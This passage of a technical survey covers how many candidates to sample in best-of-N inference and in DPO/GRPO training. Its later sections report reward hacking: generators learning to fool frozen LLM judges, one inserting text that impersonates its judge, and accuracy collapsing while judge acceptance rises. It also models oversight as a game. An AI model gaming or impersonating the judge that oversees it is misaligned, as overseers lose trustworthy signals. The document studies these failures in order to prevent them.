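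The calculation is simple when candidates arrive one at a time and quality means the judge's percentile. Suppose the best percentile so far is u and another candidate costs c, measured in the same units. The new candidate's percentile v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it helps only if it exceeds u. The expected gain is the integral of v − u from u to 1, which is (1 − u)²/2. This is no greater than c once

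u ≥ 1 − √(2c)

Each candidate passes this threshold with probability √(2c), so the average number of candidates is n = 1/√(2c). The accepted candidate lies, on average, halfway between the threshold and 1, at a percentile of 1 − 1/(2n). With a fixed N, the best candidate's average percentile is N/(N + 1).

| Average percentile | Fixed N | Average number with stopping | Stopping threshold | Cost per candidate (c) |
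|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.0002 |

Stopping early can save almost half the candidates, though the number needed varies from prompt to prompt. At a threshold of 0.80, the system stops after the first candidate 20% of the time but needs more than nine 13% of the time.

In practice, a score's percentile is not known in advance because the distribution of scores differs between prompts. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate it during sampling. After generating a minimum number of candidates, their algorithm exponentiates the scores and fits an exponential distribution to those above the median. It then estimates the stopping threshold optimistically, so uncertainty about the distribution leads to more sampling.

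To compare prompts, the algorithm converts each score v into an acceptance rate, a rough estimate of the chance that a user would accept the answer:

min{ 1, 2e^v / (e^v + e^κ) }

The benchmark κ is the estimated 99th percentile of scores for the prompt. An answer that scores at or above κ is always accepted, and one that scores a point below it is accepted 54% of the time.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the adaptive rule on 1,600 combinations of 200 prompts, four generators and two reward models. They generated 960 responses for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the rule needed 15–35% fewer candidates than a fixed N that reached the same rate, and it saved more at stricter targets. When both methods used the same average number of candidates, the adaptive rule found the higher-scoring answer more than 54% of the time at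 most cost settings, where 50% would mean no advantage.

The acceptance formula depends on the scale of the judge's scores. Jacobson and colleagues found that scores for answers to the same prompt had typical standard deviations of 0.63 to 0.97 for the two reward models in this experiment, but less than 0.01 for a third. With that third model, an answer one standard deviation below the benchmark would be accepted more than 99% of the time, and the rule would stop almost immediately unless the scores were rescaled.

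### When waiting is expensive

Sampling one candidate at a time saves computation but takes longer. If each candidate takes five seconds, five in sequence take 25 seconds, while nine in parallel could finish in little more than five. When a user is waiting for an answer, avoiding that delay may matter more than saving the computation for four candidates.

Jacobson and colleagues limit the process to two batches. The system generates the first batch in parallel and records its best score and how long it took. If the best percentile so far is u, a second batch of m candidates improves it by an average of

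m/(m + 1) − u + u^(m+1)/(m + 1)

The system draws the second batch only if this gain outweighs the compute needed for the candidates and the expected wait combined, and it chooses the batch size with the largest net gain. The time taken by the first batch helps predict the wait because a busy server usually stays busy for a while.

For example, if the score u is 0.90, another ten candidates would add about 0.038. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per candidate and 0.005 per second of waiting. Ten more candidates are then worth generating if the expected wait is under about 5.5 seconds. If a slow first batch raises the expected wait above that, the same score is high enough to stop.

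Jacobson and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 24 combinations of generator, reward model and prompt set. They drew batch times from an assumed distribution and compared total costs at the average judge percentile that best-of-40 reached. In the table below, a price of 10 means one second of waiting adds as much to the total cost as ten candidates.

| Part of waiting time that grows with batch size | Price of one second, in candidates | Saving if the rule ignores measured time | Saving if the rule uses it |
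|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| None | 10 | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| None | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Half | 10 | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| Half | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| All | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| All | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% |

The saving is largest when waiting time is proportional to batch size, as when a full server handles candidates in turn. Jacobson and colleagues expect typical servers to lie between the extremes, and in the middle case the saving was only 2.6%. Even that figure assumes that waiting times vary widely and that the first batch's speed perfectly predicts the second's. Having to estimate percentiles also reduces the saving. With no penalty for waiting, the saving was 10.1%, but it would have been 25% if the system had known the exact percentile of its best candidate.

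The researchers ran no tests on a live server, and they disclose that AI tools wrote most of the simulation code and that they did not review all of it line by line. They also point out a fairness problem. Two users with the same question could get answers of different quality because one asked at a busy time.

### Cheap candidates and a wrong judge

These stopping rules maximise the judge score minus cost, with no estimate of how often the judge is wrong. Jacobson and colleagues state that their method does not mitigate a reward model's biases. The savings have the same limitation because they were measured by comparing methods at equal judge scores.

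The painkiller example shows how much the outcome can depend on the penalty for each candidate. Suppose the system knows the distribution of judge scores and the penalty is 0.05 points. After a vague answer, another candidate raises the best score by an average of 1.06 points, so the system continues. After a careful answer, the expected gain is only 0.02 points, so it stops. It returns the careful answer 96% of the time and the falsehood 4% of the time. Average quality is 7.7 with about two candidates, which is better than any fixed N.

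If cheaper computing lowers the penalty per candidate to 0.01 points, a careful answer no longer justifies stopping, and the system continues until it finds the confident falsehood, which takes 50 candidates on average. Every answer it selects is then wrong, and quality falls to 1. A hard maximum of four candidates would restore the quality of best-of-4, so an operator who uses a stopping rule still needs a cap chosen with trusted labels. Yano and colleagues' rule, which stops when wrong answers appear likely to win, accounts for the judge's errors but applies only to tasks with right and wrong answers.

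Stopping early provides some incidental protection at a given average percentile. At an average of 0.90, the sequential rule returns an answer from the judge's top 1% only 5% of the time, compared with about 9% for best-of-9. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper.

### Changing how the system selects

Another approach keeps a large N but makes selection more cautious. InferenceTimePessimism does this by limiting how much selection can raise the probability of any answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar.

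One method trains a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of the generator's ordinary responses. The predictor should be accurate on responses like those and less accurate on unusual ones. At selection time, the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the judge score and returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score. Training the predictor requires prompts and generated responses but no human labels, although choosing the penalty's strength still requires some measure of quality.

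Yu and colleagues tested this caution penalty with a 3-billion-parameter generator and up to 512 candidates. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, then applied it to GSM8K and two harder collections, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
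|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Judge score with caution penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and accuracy at 512 candidates by 9.6 points. Yu and colleagues report larger gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, but these are relative, and the second compares the combined method's peak with the judge's accuracy at 512 candidates. Some overoptimisation remained with the penalty, since accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak.

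A cap could have achieved much of the improvement. Capping N at the judge's best value would have raised its GSM8K accuracy from 71.5% to 79.3% while generating fewer candidates. The penalty adds a further 3.3 points but requires two extra network passes per candidate. These can run in parallel with ordinary scoring and take about as much computation as scoring the candidate again.

On the two harder collections, ignoring the judge and choosing the most familiar response worked best. This suggests that the judge was a poor guide there, but it is also unclear what the penalty detects. In one example, the judge ranked a wrong answer at the top of 1,000 candidates, while the penalty moved it close to the bottom. Yu and colleagues think this was probably because the answer broke the required format. Unfamiliarity may be a useful warning sign on such problems but a poor one where the best answer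 is unusual, and the penalty may miss a false answer in ordinary wording.

The predictor's design also affects the results. A predictor trained on the outputs of a random network, instead of the reward model's representation, never raised peak accuracy above that of the judge alone. Larger predictors reproduced the representation more accurately but led to worse selections, apparently because they also reproduced it accurately for unusual responses.

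*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects candidates to the shape of the reward distribution. In theory, choosing the highest-scoring candidate is better when the distribution has a light upper tail, where extreme scores are rare. With a heavy tail, very high scores are more common and errors at the extreme can dominate, so the theory supports more caution. The method moves between these two policies using the Tsallis divergence, a family of distance measures with an adjustable parameter that includes KL divergence as a limiting case.

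Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across a range of generators and reward models. The Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is, uses the highest observed scores and requires no second judge, but it can be unreliable with few candidates because few scores lie in the tail. A heavy tail may mean that a few answers are outstanding or that the judge badly overrates them, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

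### Checking that a provider stopped

An adaptive rule creates a further problem when a company runs the generator and charges for each candidate. The company reports the number of candidates itself, and it earns more by generating more than the rule requires. Publishing the stopping rule and the full list of outputs would seem to solve this, because anyone could check whether the company should have stopped earlier under the rule.

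Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, show that this check is inadequate. They study majority voting, in which a system generates several reasoning paths, stops once one answer is far enough ahead, and returns the most common answer. A dishonest provider can generate extra answers and change the reported order so that each one appears necessary. The outputs are all genuine, but the user pays for some that the stopping rule did not require.

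A statistical audit also has limited power to detect an inflated list from a single query, because the list can look like ordinary bad luck. In experiments on mathematics, science and question answering, Qiu and colleagues let the provider anticipate the most powerful audit of one list and stop adding answers before triggering it. The provider could add only a few answers for most queries, but hundreds or thousands for some. Making the audit stricter or more lenient had little effect. Best-of-N rules can be manipulated in a similar way, since low-scoring candidates placed before the winner also look like bad luck.

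Auditors can detect more by combining many queries, because a provider that follows the stopping rule will sometimes need many candidates but should not need too many on average. Qiu and colleagues also suggest secure hardware or cryptographic proofs that the computation followed the rule, though these are hard to apply to proprietary models. A flat price per query would remove the incentive to generate too many candidates, but it would reward a provider for secretly generating too few. A hard maximum leaves the incentive to generate too many in place but limits how much the provider can overcharge per query.

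## How many candidates to sample per prompt in training

In training, the number of candidates sampled per prompt determines which comparisons the generator learns from, rather than affecting a single answer as it does at inference. The losing candidates therefore matter as well as the winners. Developers choose this number when they build preference pairs and when they set the group size G in GRPO.

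### Building preference pairs

To build a preference pair, a developer samples N candidates for a prompt and takes the one the judge ranks highest as the preferred answer. Best-versus-worst pairing uses the lowest-ranked candidate as the rejected answer. Best-versus-random pairing draws the rejected answer at random from the other N − 1. The two methods are identical when N is 2.

The choice matters when the judge is wrong. In the painkiller example, the judge gives the confident falsehood 9 points, the careful answer 8 and the vague answer 6. The falsehood becomes the preferred answer about 10% of the time with five candidates and about 98% with 200. With 200 candidates, best-versus-worst pairing teaches the generator to prefer the falsehood to the vague answer. Best-versus-random pairing does more damage, because the rejected answer is the careful one in about half the pairs.

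### What N does to the learned reward

Developers also use such pairs to train reward models. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from them under the Bradley–Terry loss. They assume that the judge always ranks the candidates correctly, so their results don't address how easily a generator can exploit the judge.

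They start with a simplified version of best-versus-random pairing, in which the rejected answer is a fresh sample from the generator. With unlimited data, the learned reward of an answer y is then

r(y) = log[ P_N(y) / π₀(y) ] + constant

where P_N(y) is the probability that best-of-N returns y and π₀(y) is the generator's own probability. If there are many possible answers and no ties, the ratio is N·u^(N−1), where u is the answer's percentile. Two answers at percentiles u and v therefore differ in learned reward by

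(N − 1) · log(u/v)

Raising N widens the gaps between the answers' scores without changing their order. The table shows these gaps as Bradley–Terry probabilities that the better answer is preferred.

| Answers compared | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th and 90th percentile | 52% | 59% | 81% |
| 90th and 50th percentile | 64% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 10th and 1st percentile | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

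Wider gaps make learning easier because a small estimation error is less likely to reverse the order of two answers. The gaps are much wider at the bottom of the range than at the top, so this data teaches a reward model more about avoiding bad answers than about choosing between good ones. Drawing the rejected answer from a separate worst-of-N sample corrects the imbalance. The difference in reward becomes (N − 1) · [log(u/v) + log((1 − v)/(1 − u))], and even with N = 2, the figure in the top row of the table rises from 52% to 92%.

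In real pairs, both answers come from the same set of candidates, and the preferred one always ranks higher. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the learned reward depends on how tightly the model limits its scores. For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned reward approaches the simplified formulas as N grows.

The disadvantage of a large N is that the pairs cover fewer kinds of comparison. Best-versus-worst pairing mostly compares the very top of the range with the very bottom, and best-versus-random pairing almost always includes an answer from the top. Both methods rarely compare two middling answers, so the reward model must infer their order indirectly. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce, and a small N with more pairs when labels are cheap.

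Their experiments partly support this advice. On synthetic data, larger values of N were more accurate with few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On real prompts, with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, N = 2 eventually matched larger values but never beat them. In that setting, 2,048 best-versus-random pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated answers. An existing reward model supplied both the training preferences and the test labels, so the judge was again correct by definition.

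Whether N = 16 saves labelling effort depends on how annotators find the best answer. A knockout tournament takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues give an upper bound of log₂ N, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. At N = 16, the 2,048 pairs would need 30,720 comparisons, compared with 8,192 for the larger set at N = 2. N = 16 therefore saves effort only if an annotator can pick the best of 16 answers almost at a glance, as may be possible with images.

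### Larger pools in DPO

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how N affects the finished generator. They trained four generators of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO, sampling between 5 and 200 candidates per prompt and using the reward model ArmoRM to choose the pairs. Because ArmoRM is fallible, the experiment could reveal exploitation of its errors. They evaluated the generators on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares a generator's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the comparing model's preference for long answers.

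With best-versus-worst pairing, more candidates did not help. One generator's results fluctuated, two generators got worse, and the fourth improved slightly before declining.

To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 candidates per prompt and chose seven: those with the highest and lowest scores, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 pairings. The best results usually came from pairing the candidate two standard deviations above the mean with the candidate two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best candidate with the worst. Pairs with similar scores did badly, with the candidates one and two standard deviations above the mean giving only 34.6%.

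The rejected answer seems to be the problem in best-versus-worst pairing. When it was held at two standard deviations below the mean, win rates generally rose with the preferred answer's score. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of 200 candidates is on average 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, which may make it too easy to reject. In DPO, a pair's weight in the update is proportional to σ(−z), where z is β times the log-ratio gap that the generator has already learned between the two answers. The weight is 0.5 at the start and less than 0.05 once z reaches 3, so an easy pair soon contributes little to training. Best-versus-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best win rate, which Xiao and colleagues see as a possible sign of overfitting. Some of the lowest-scoring answers may also have been decent ones that ArmoRM underrated, and the experiment cannot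 separate the two explanations.

They then tested a simpler rule: the preferred answer is the highest-scoring of all N candidates, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of five random ones. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean. Under a normal distribution, however, it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below, and reaching 2 would take about 27 candidates. Win rates still rose for all four generators as N increased from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop after 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

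The gain was small for the extra computing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 49.1% with the new rule and 400 candidates, compared with 48.2% in an earlier published DPO result that used conventional pairing and five candidates. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, had reached 53.7% with five candidates. The new rule's advantage looks larger against Xiao and colleagues' own run of conventional DPO with 400 candidates, which reached 42.0%.

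Taking the best of 200 as the preferred answer caused little visible harm, so these generators probably did not learn much from ArmoRM's errors. But an error that ArmoRM shares with the language model that judges AlpacaEval would not show up. Pairing by standard deviations also does not protect against a badly overrated answer. In the painkiller example, the mean judge score is 7.1 and the standard deviation is 1.0, so the confident falsehood is the answer closest to two standard deviations above the mean.

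### When the pool size hardly matters

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, found no trend in win rate against GPT-4o between one and seven candidates per prompt. They trained the generator, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with Direct Nash Optimization, which in practice repeats DPO over several rounds with new candidates each time. In each round, GPT-4o also answered every prompt, then rated its own answer and the generator's candidates from 0 to 6. An answer rated at least 5 could be preferred, and normally any answer at least two points lower could be its rejected partner.

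| Candidates per prompt | Selected pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,733 | 44.9% | 39.7% |
| 3 | 28,346 | 46.0% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 68,524 | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| 7 | 68,819 | 44.2% | 38.8% |

The length-controlled win rates differ by at most 2.1 points. Each row comes from a single training run, and the standard error of a raw win rate is as high as 1.9 points without counting variation between runs, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The number of pairs also varied tenfold, and more pairs meant more updates, so the table does not isolate the effect of the number of candidates.

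The pairing rule may explain why seven candidates did no harm. It accepts every pair that meets the thresholds, so a larger pool provides more pairs but not more extreme ones. The preferred answers had average ratings of 5.8 to 5.9 in all four settings, and the rejected answers averaged about 3.4.

Although its judge was fallible, the study is a weak test of exploitation because GPT-4o rated the candidates, wrote the competing answers and judged the final win rates. A generator that had only learned to get high ratings from GPT-4o would look as if it had improved.

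The pool's composition mattered more than its size. Removing GPT-4o's answers lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6.9 points, over three times the spread in the table. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *InCo-DPO*, with ArmoRM as the judge. In their method, a stronger model writes the first few tokens of each candidate and the generator completes it. Two such candidates gave about the same performance as five that the generator wrote alone.

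Wang and colleagues also found that performance rose with the number of candidates and then levelled off, and they considered five the best compromise between quality and compute. They paired the best candidate with the worst, and Xiao and colleagues also found no benefit from using more than five candidates with this pairing. Five is a reasonable starting point for DPO with a reward model as the judge, though all these experiments used small generators and automatic evaluation.

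### What a larger group does in GRPO

A GRPO group whose candidates all score the same provides no training signal. This happens often when an answer key gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the generator solves a problem with probability p, a group of G candidates contains both correct and wrong answers with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Probability of a correct answer | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
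|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% |

The figures for 90% and 99% are the same as those for 10% and 1%. For a problem of medium difficulty, a group of four usually provides a signal, and a developer could use the remaining candidates on other problems. A very hard problem often gives no signal even with 32 candidates.

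A larger group also makes each update less noisy. Random variation in the group's average score shrinks in proportion to 1/√G, while the compute needed to generate and judge the candidates grows in proportion to G. Going from 8 to 32 candidates halves that variation but takes four times the compute.

Group size also changes how strongly GRPO reinforces rare answers. If one candidate in a group of G scores 1 and the rest score 0, the winner's advantage is √(G − 1), which is 2.6 in a group of 8 and 5.6 in a group of 32. The loss averages over the group, which counteracts this increase, but a larger group is also more likely to contain a rare winner. If only one kind of answer scores 1 and the generator produces it 1% of the time, that answer's expected weight in the update (the sum of the winners' advantages divided by G) roughly doubles between G = 8 and G = 32. This helps the generator learn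 rare correct solutions when the answer key is reliable, but reinforces rare exploits when the judge is fallible.

Even so, a large G is less dangerous in a single update than a large N in best-of-N. In the painkiller example, best-of-200 almost always returns the confident falsehood. A GRPO group of 200 reinforces every answer that scores above the group's average, and on average about 92% of the positive weight goes to the careful answer because it is far more common. The falsehood's advantage is still about twice the careful answer's, 1.9 compared with 0.9, so its share can grow over many updates even if G never changes.

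### Experiments on group size

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with groups of 4, 8, 16 or 32 candidates per problem. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. After training on the same number of problems, the models trained with groups of 32 made the fewest errors on new problems.

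However, a group of 32 takes about eight times as much compute per problem as a group of 4. When Tan and colleagues compared models at equal compute, small groups did better when compute was limited, because they allowed training on more problems, and large groups did better when it was plentiful.

A developer with few problems can also use the compute for several passes with a small group. In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues kept total training fixed and found no significant loss when they used each problem up to 25 times, although 100 times led to overfitting. Four passes with G = 8 produce as many candidates per problem as one pass with G = 32, and the later candidates come from a generator that has already improved. Tan and colleagues did not compare these two options directly. The answers in their experiments were checkable, so the results provide no evidence about how group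 size affects exploitation of a fallible judge.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested larger groups of candidates per prompt. They trained generators to decide whether online content broke a policy and to explain the decision. The table gives the scores on two of their tasks.

| Task | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
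|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Scores on task 2 stopped improving at about 32 candidates. Scores on task 1 improved sharply up to 64 candidates, then dropped at 128. Liu and colleagues describe the overall pattern as saturation. The drop on task 1 might be an early sign of exploitation, but it could also be chance. The table has no error ranges, and those for the study's other results on this task range from about ±0.01 to more than ±0.1.

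The drop is also hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues do not specify which combination of rewards they used in the group-size test. Their full training recipe combines a check against the correct label, rewards for format and length, and a grade for the reasoning, which a language model can assign. They report that the language model's capacity limits group size in practice, because it must grade every candidate on several criteria.

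Some of the improvement on task 1 may come from using more candidates in each update, regardless of group size. In another test on that task, Liu and colleagues raised the effective batch size (the number of samples used in each update) from 128 to 1,024. The share of violations the model caught at 90% precision rose from 18% to 81%. A developer who sees noisy training could try adding prompts to each update before enlarging the groups.

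### Giving some prompts more candidates

With a fixed group size, the generator samples as many candidates for a problem it always solves as for one it could learn from. Adaptive allocation shifts candidates towards prompts likely to produce a useful mixture of scores.

The simplest version drops prompts between rounds of training. In *Search-E1*, Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) do this for a generator that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. They train with GRPO, sampling five candidates per question and rewarding exact matches with a reference answer. After each round, they sample five new candidates for every question used in that round and remove the question from later GRPO rounds if all five are correct. The correct new candidates also guide a separate stage of training.

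Five candidates give only a rough estimate of a question's difficulty. If the generator solves a question 80% of the time, it will get all five answers right about a third of the time, so the rule removes some questions it could learn from. Questions with five wrong answers stay in training. If the generator's success rate on such a question is 1%, about 95% of its groups of five will contain no correct answer and so give no signal.

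Liu and colleagues' filter for moderation examples is stricter. They sampled six answers to each of 677 examples and found 61 on which the answers disagreed. On this task, training on those 61 gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set and 0.79 for the 566 examples they classed as easy. Removing only the hardest examples gave 0.86, slightly below the full set, although Liu and colleagues claim that removing them consistently improves results.

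A system can also adjust the group size during sampling. For example, it might begin with four candidates and add 28 more only if all four receive the same score. On problems that the generator solves half the time, the system samples 7.5 candidates on average and almost always gets a mixed group, with both correct and wrong answers. At a 10% success rate, it samples about 22 candidates on average and gets a mixed group 97% of the time. At 1%, it samples 31 on average, and 72% of the groups still provide no signal. The rule saves samples on the easier problems, and it needs a maximum so that the system does not use up its sampling budget on nearly impossible ones.

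Using the same scores to choose the group size and calculate the advantages introduces a bias. At a true success rate of 10%, the average success rate in these groups is about 16%, because sampling stops early when the first four candidates include a correct answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, so the bias carries into the advantages. Basing the decision on a separate sample, as Liang and colleagues do when they remove questions, avoids the bias but requires extra candidates.

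These rules work best with an answer key, which often gives tied scores. A reward model's scores hardly ever tie exactly, so a rule that keeps sampling until scores differ would stop almost immediately. GRPO would also magnify trivial differences, because it divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If the reward model's random error is larger than 0.001, the generator learns mostly noise from the first group. With a reward model, an adaptive rule should compare the spread of scores with the model's known error and skip groups whose differences are too small to trust.

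## Why limits per prompt do not bound a whole training run

A cap on group size applies to one update, and a training run repeats that update hundreds or thousands of times. The selection within each group can therefore be mild while the change over the whole run is large.

### How mild selections add up

Suppose, as an idealisation, that a developer trains a generator until its single samples have the same distribution as its best-of-4 answers had before, then repeats the process with the new generator. After the first round, each new sample is equivalent to the best of four original ones, so the best of four new samples is equivalent to the best of 16 original ones. After k rounds, a single sample is equivalent to the best of 4^k original samples, although the judge never compares more than four candidates at a time.

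The table applies this to the painkiller example.

| Rounds of training | Equivalent N | Share of falsehoods | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 8% | 7.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 28% | 6.1 |
| 3 | 64 | 73% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 256 | 99% | 1.0 |

Four candidates is the best cap for a single selection, but after two rounds at that cap, the answers are worse than if the developer had never used the judge. One GRPO update changes the generator far less than one of these rounds, so the drift takes more updates.

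### Rare exploits get many chances

If a generator produces an exploit in 0.1% of rollouts, under 1% of groups of eight will contain it, so someone who reads a few dozen groups will probably not see it. But a run of 150 steps with eight groups per step produces 9,600 rollouts, and the exploit will appear in about ten of them even if training never makes it more likely.

At inference, the exploit would stay this rare however many users the system served, but in training each rewarded occurrence can raise the probability of the next. Suppose, for illustration, that every update raises the odds of the exploit by 5%. The first update raises its share of rollouts from 0.1% to 0.105%, which nobody would notice. After 150 updates the share is 60%, and the run has produced about 1,200 exploiting rollouts instead of the ten expected at a constant 0.1%. Real growth would be more erratic at first, because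 94% of the early steps would not contain the exploit.

Smaller groups don't necessarily reduce this exposure. Sixteen groups of four contain as many rollouts as eight groups of eight, so the exploit has as many chances to appear.

### An experiment with tight caps

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Each GRPO step used eight problems with eight rollouts each. Each rollout was limited to 256 tokens, and the generators had no tools. The judges were eight language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which stayed frozen during runs of 150 to 250 steps. Each judge received the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

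These caps did not prevent exploitation. Wang measured accuracy on 200 held-out problems using greedy decoding, where the generator always picks the most probable next token. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points (roughly one standard error) at any stage in any of the 12 combinations of generator and judge. The judge's acceptance of the same answers rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. The table gives the results for three judges from the Qwen2.5 family.

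| Judge | Generator | Accuracy, step 0 to 150 | Answers accepted, step 0 to 150 | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% | 14 | 98% |
| 3B | 0.5B | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% | 17 | 82% |
| 7B | 0.5B | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% | 49 | 37% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% to 43% | 78% to 99% | 17 | 97% |
| 3B | 1.5B | 61% to 59% | 69% to 90% | 23 | 65% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% | 45 | 41% |

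The last two columns track wrong answers only. Wang divided the rise in the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by the largest rise possible, so a judge that went from accepting 20% of them to accepting 60% would score 50%. Onset is the step at which this measure reached 30%, and the plateau is its average over steps 101 to 150. Across all 12 combinations, onset came between steps 13 and 49, after roughly 800 to 3,200 rollouts, and plateaus ranged from 37% to 99%. In the worst collapse, the smaller generator's accuracy fell to 2% under a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge.

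Accuracy on the training rollouts rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, but that doesn't necessarily mean the generators improved. Wang checked four of the combinations at step 50 and found that the random samples had mostly become more like the greedy answers. With the 3B judge, for example, the larger generator's accuracy rose by 23 points on random samples but only 3.5 points on greedy answers, which was within the margin of error.

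The training recipe might have been too weak to teach anything, so Wang repeated it with the answer key as the reward. After 150 steps, the larger generator's accuracy on 500 held-out problems had risen by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6. Its failure to improve under the judges therefore does seem to come from them. The smaller generator gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so the judges may not be why it failed to improve.

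The wrong answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with a faulty plan or an arithmetic slip. In one, the generator worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A tighter token limit would not have singled out such answers, because they were about as long as the wrong answers the judges rejected, or shorter.

The judges also did not reliably penalise solutions that hit the limit. With the larger generator, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge accepted 97% of wrong answers that the 256-token cap had cut off. It also accepted 99.97% of complete wrong answers, so by then it was passing almost everything, and the 97% figure does not show that truncation caused its errors. The next section covers how systems truncate reasoning.

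Because Wang did not vary the group size or the token cap, the study shows that these caps were not sufficient, but not whether looser ones would have made exploitation faster or deeper. It also covered only one task, used no KL penalty and had only two to four runs per combination. Wang discloses that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, performed all the computations and wrote the manuscript, and says he checked all the figures and numbers.

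### The judge's accuracy or its lead over the generator

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges were fooled less. This may be because they are more accurate, or because they are more capable relative to the generator. If the second explanation is right, a judge that is safe today can become unsafe as the generator improves, even though its score on a fixed test stays the same.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) favour the second explanation and describe the problem as worst when the judge is weaker than the generator. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. The generator started inserting text that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it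 did so about 90% of the time. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, exploitation came sooner. But that change both made the judge less accurate and widened the gap between it and the generator, so the result fits both explanations.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between an overseer with rating E₁ and an opponent with rating E₂. They use the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer wins with probability

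1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The rating formula calculates the win rate from the rating gap alone, so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. But the ratings measure skill at a particular game, which need not rise with general capability. In a debate game built on trivia-style questions, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, which suggests that the judge's own ability mattered more than the gap. The games also involved no training against the overseer, so they are only indirect evidence of how a generator learns to exploit a judge.

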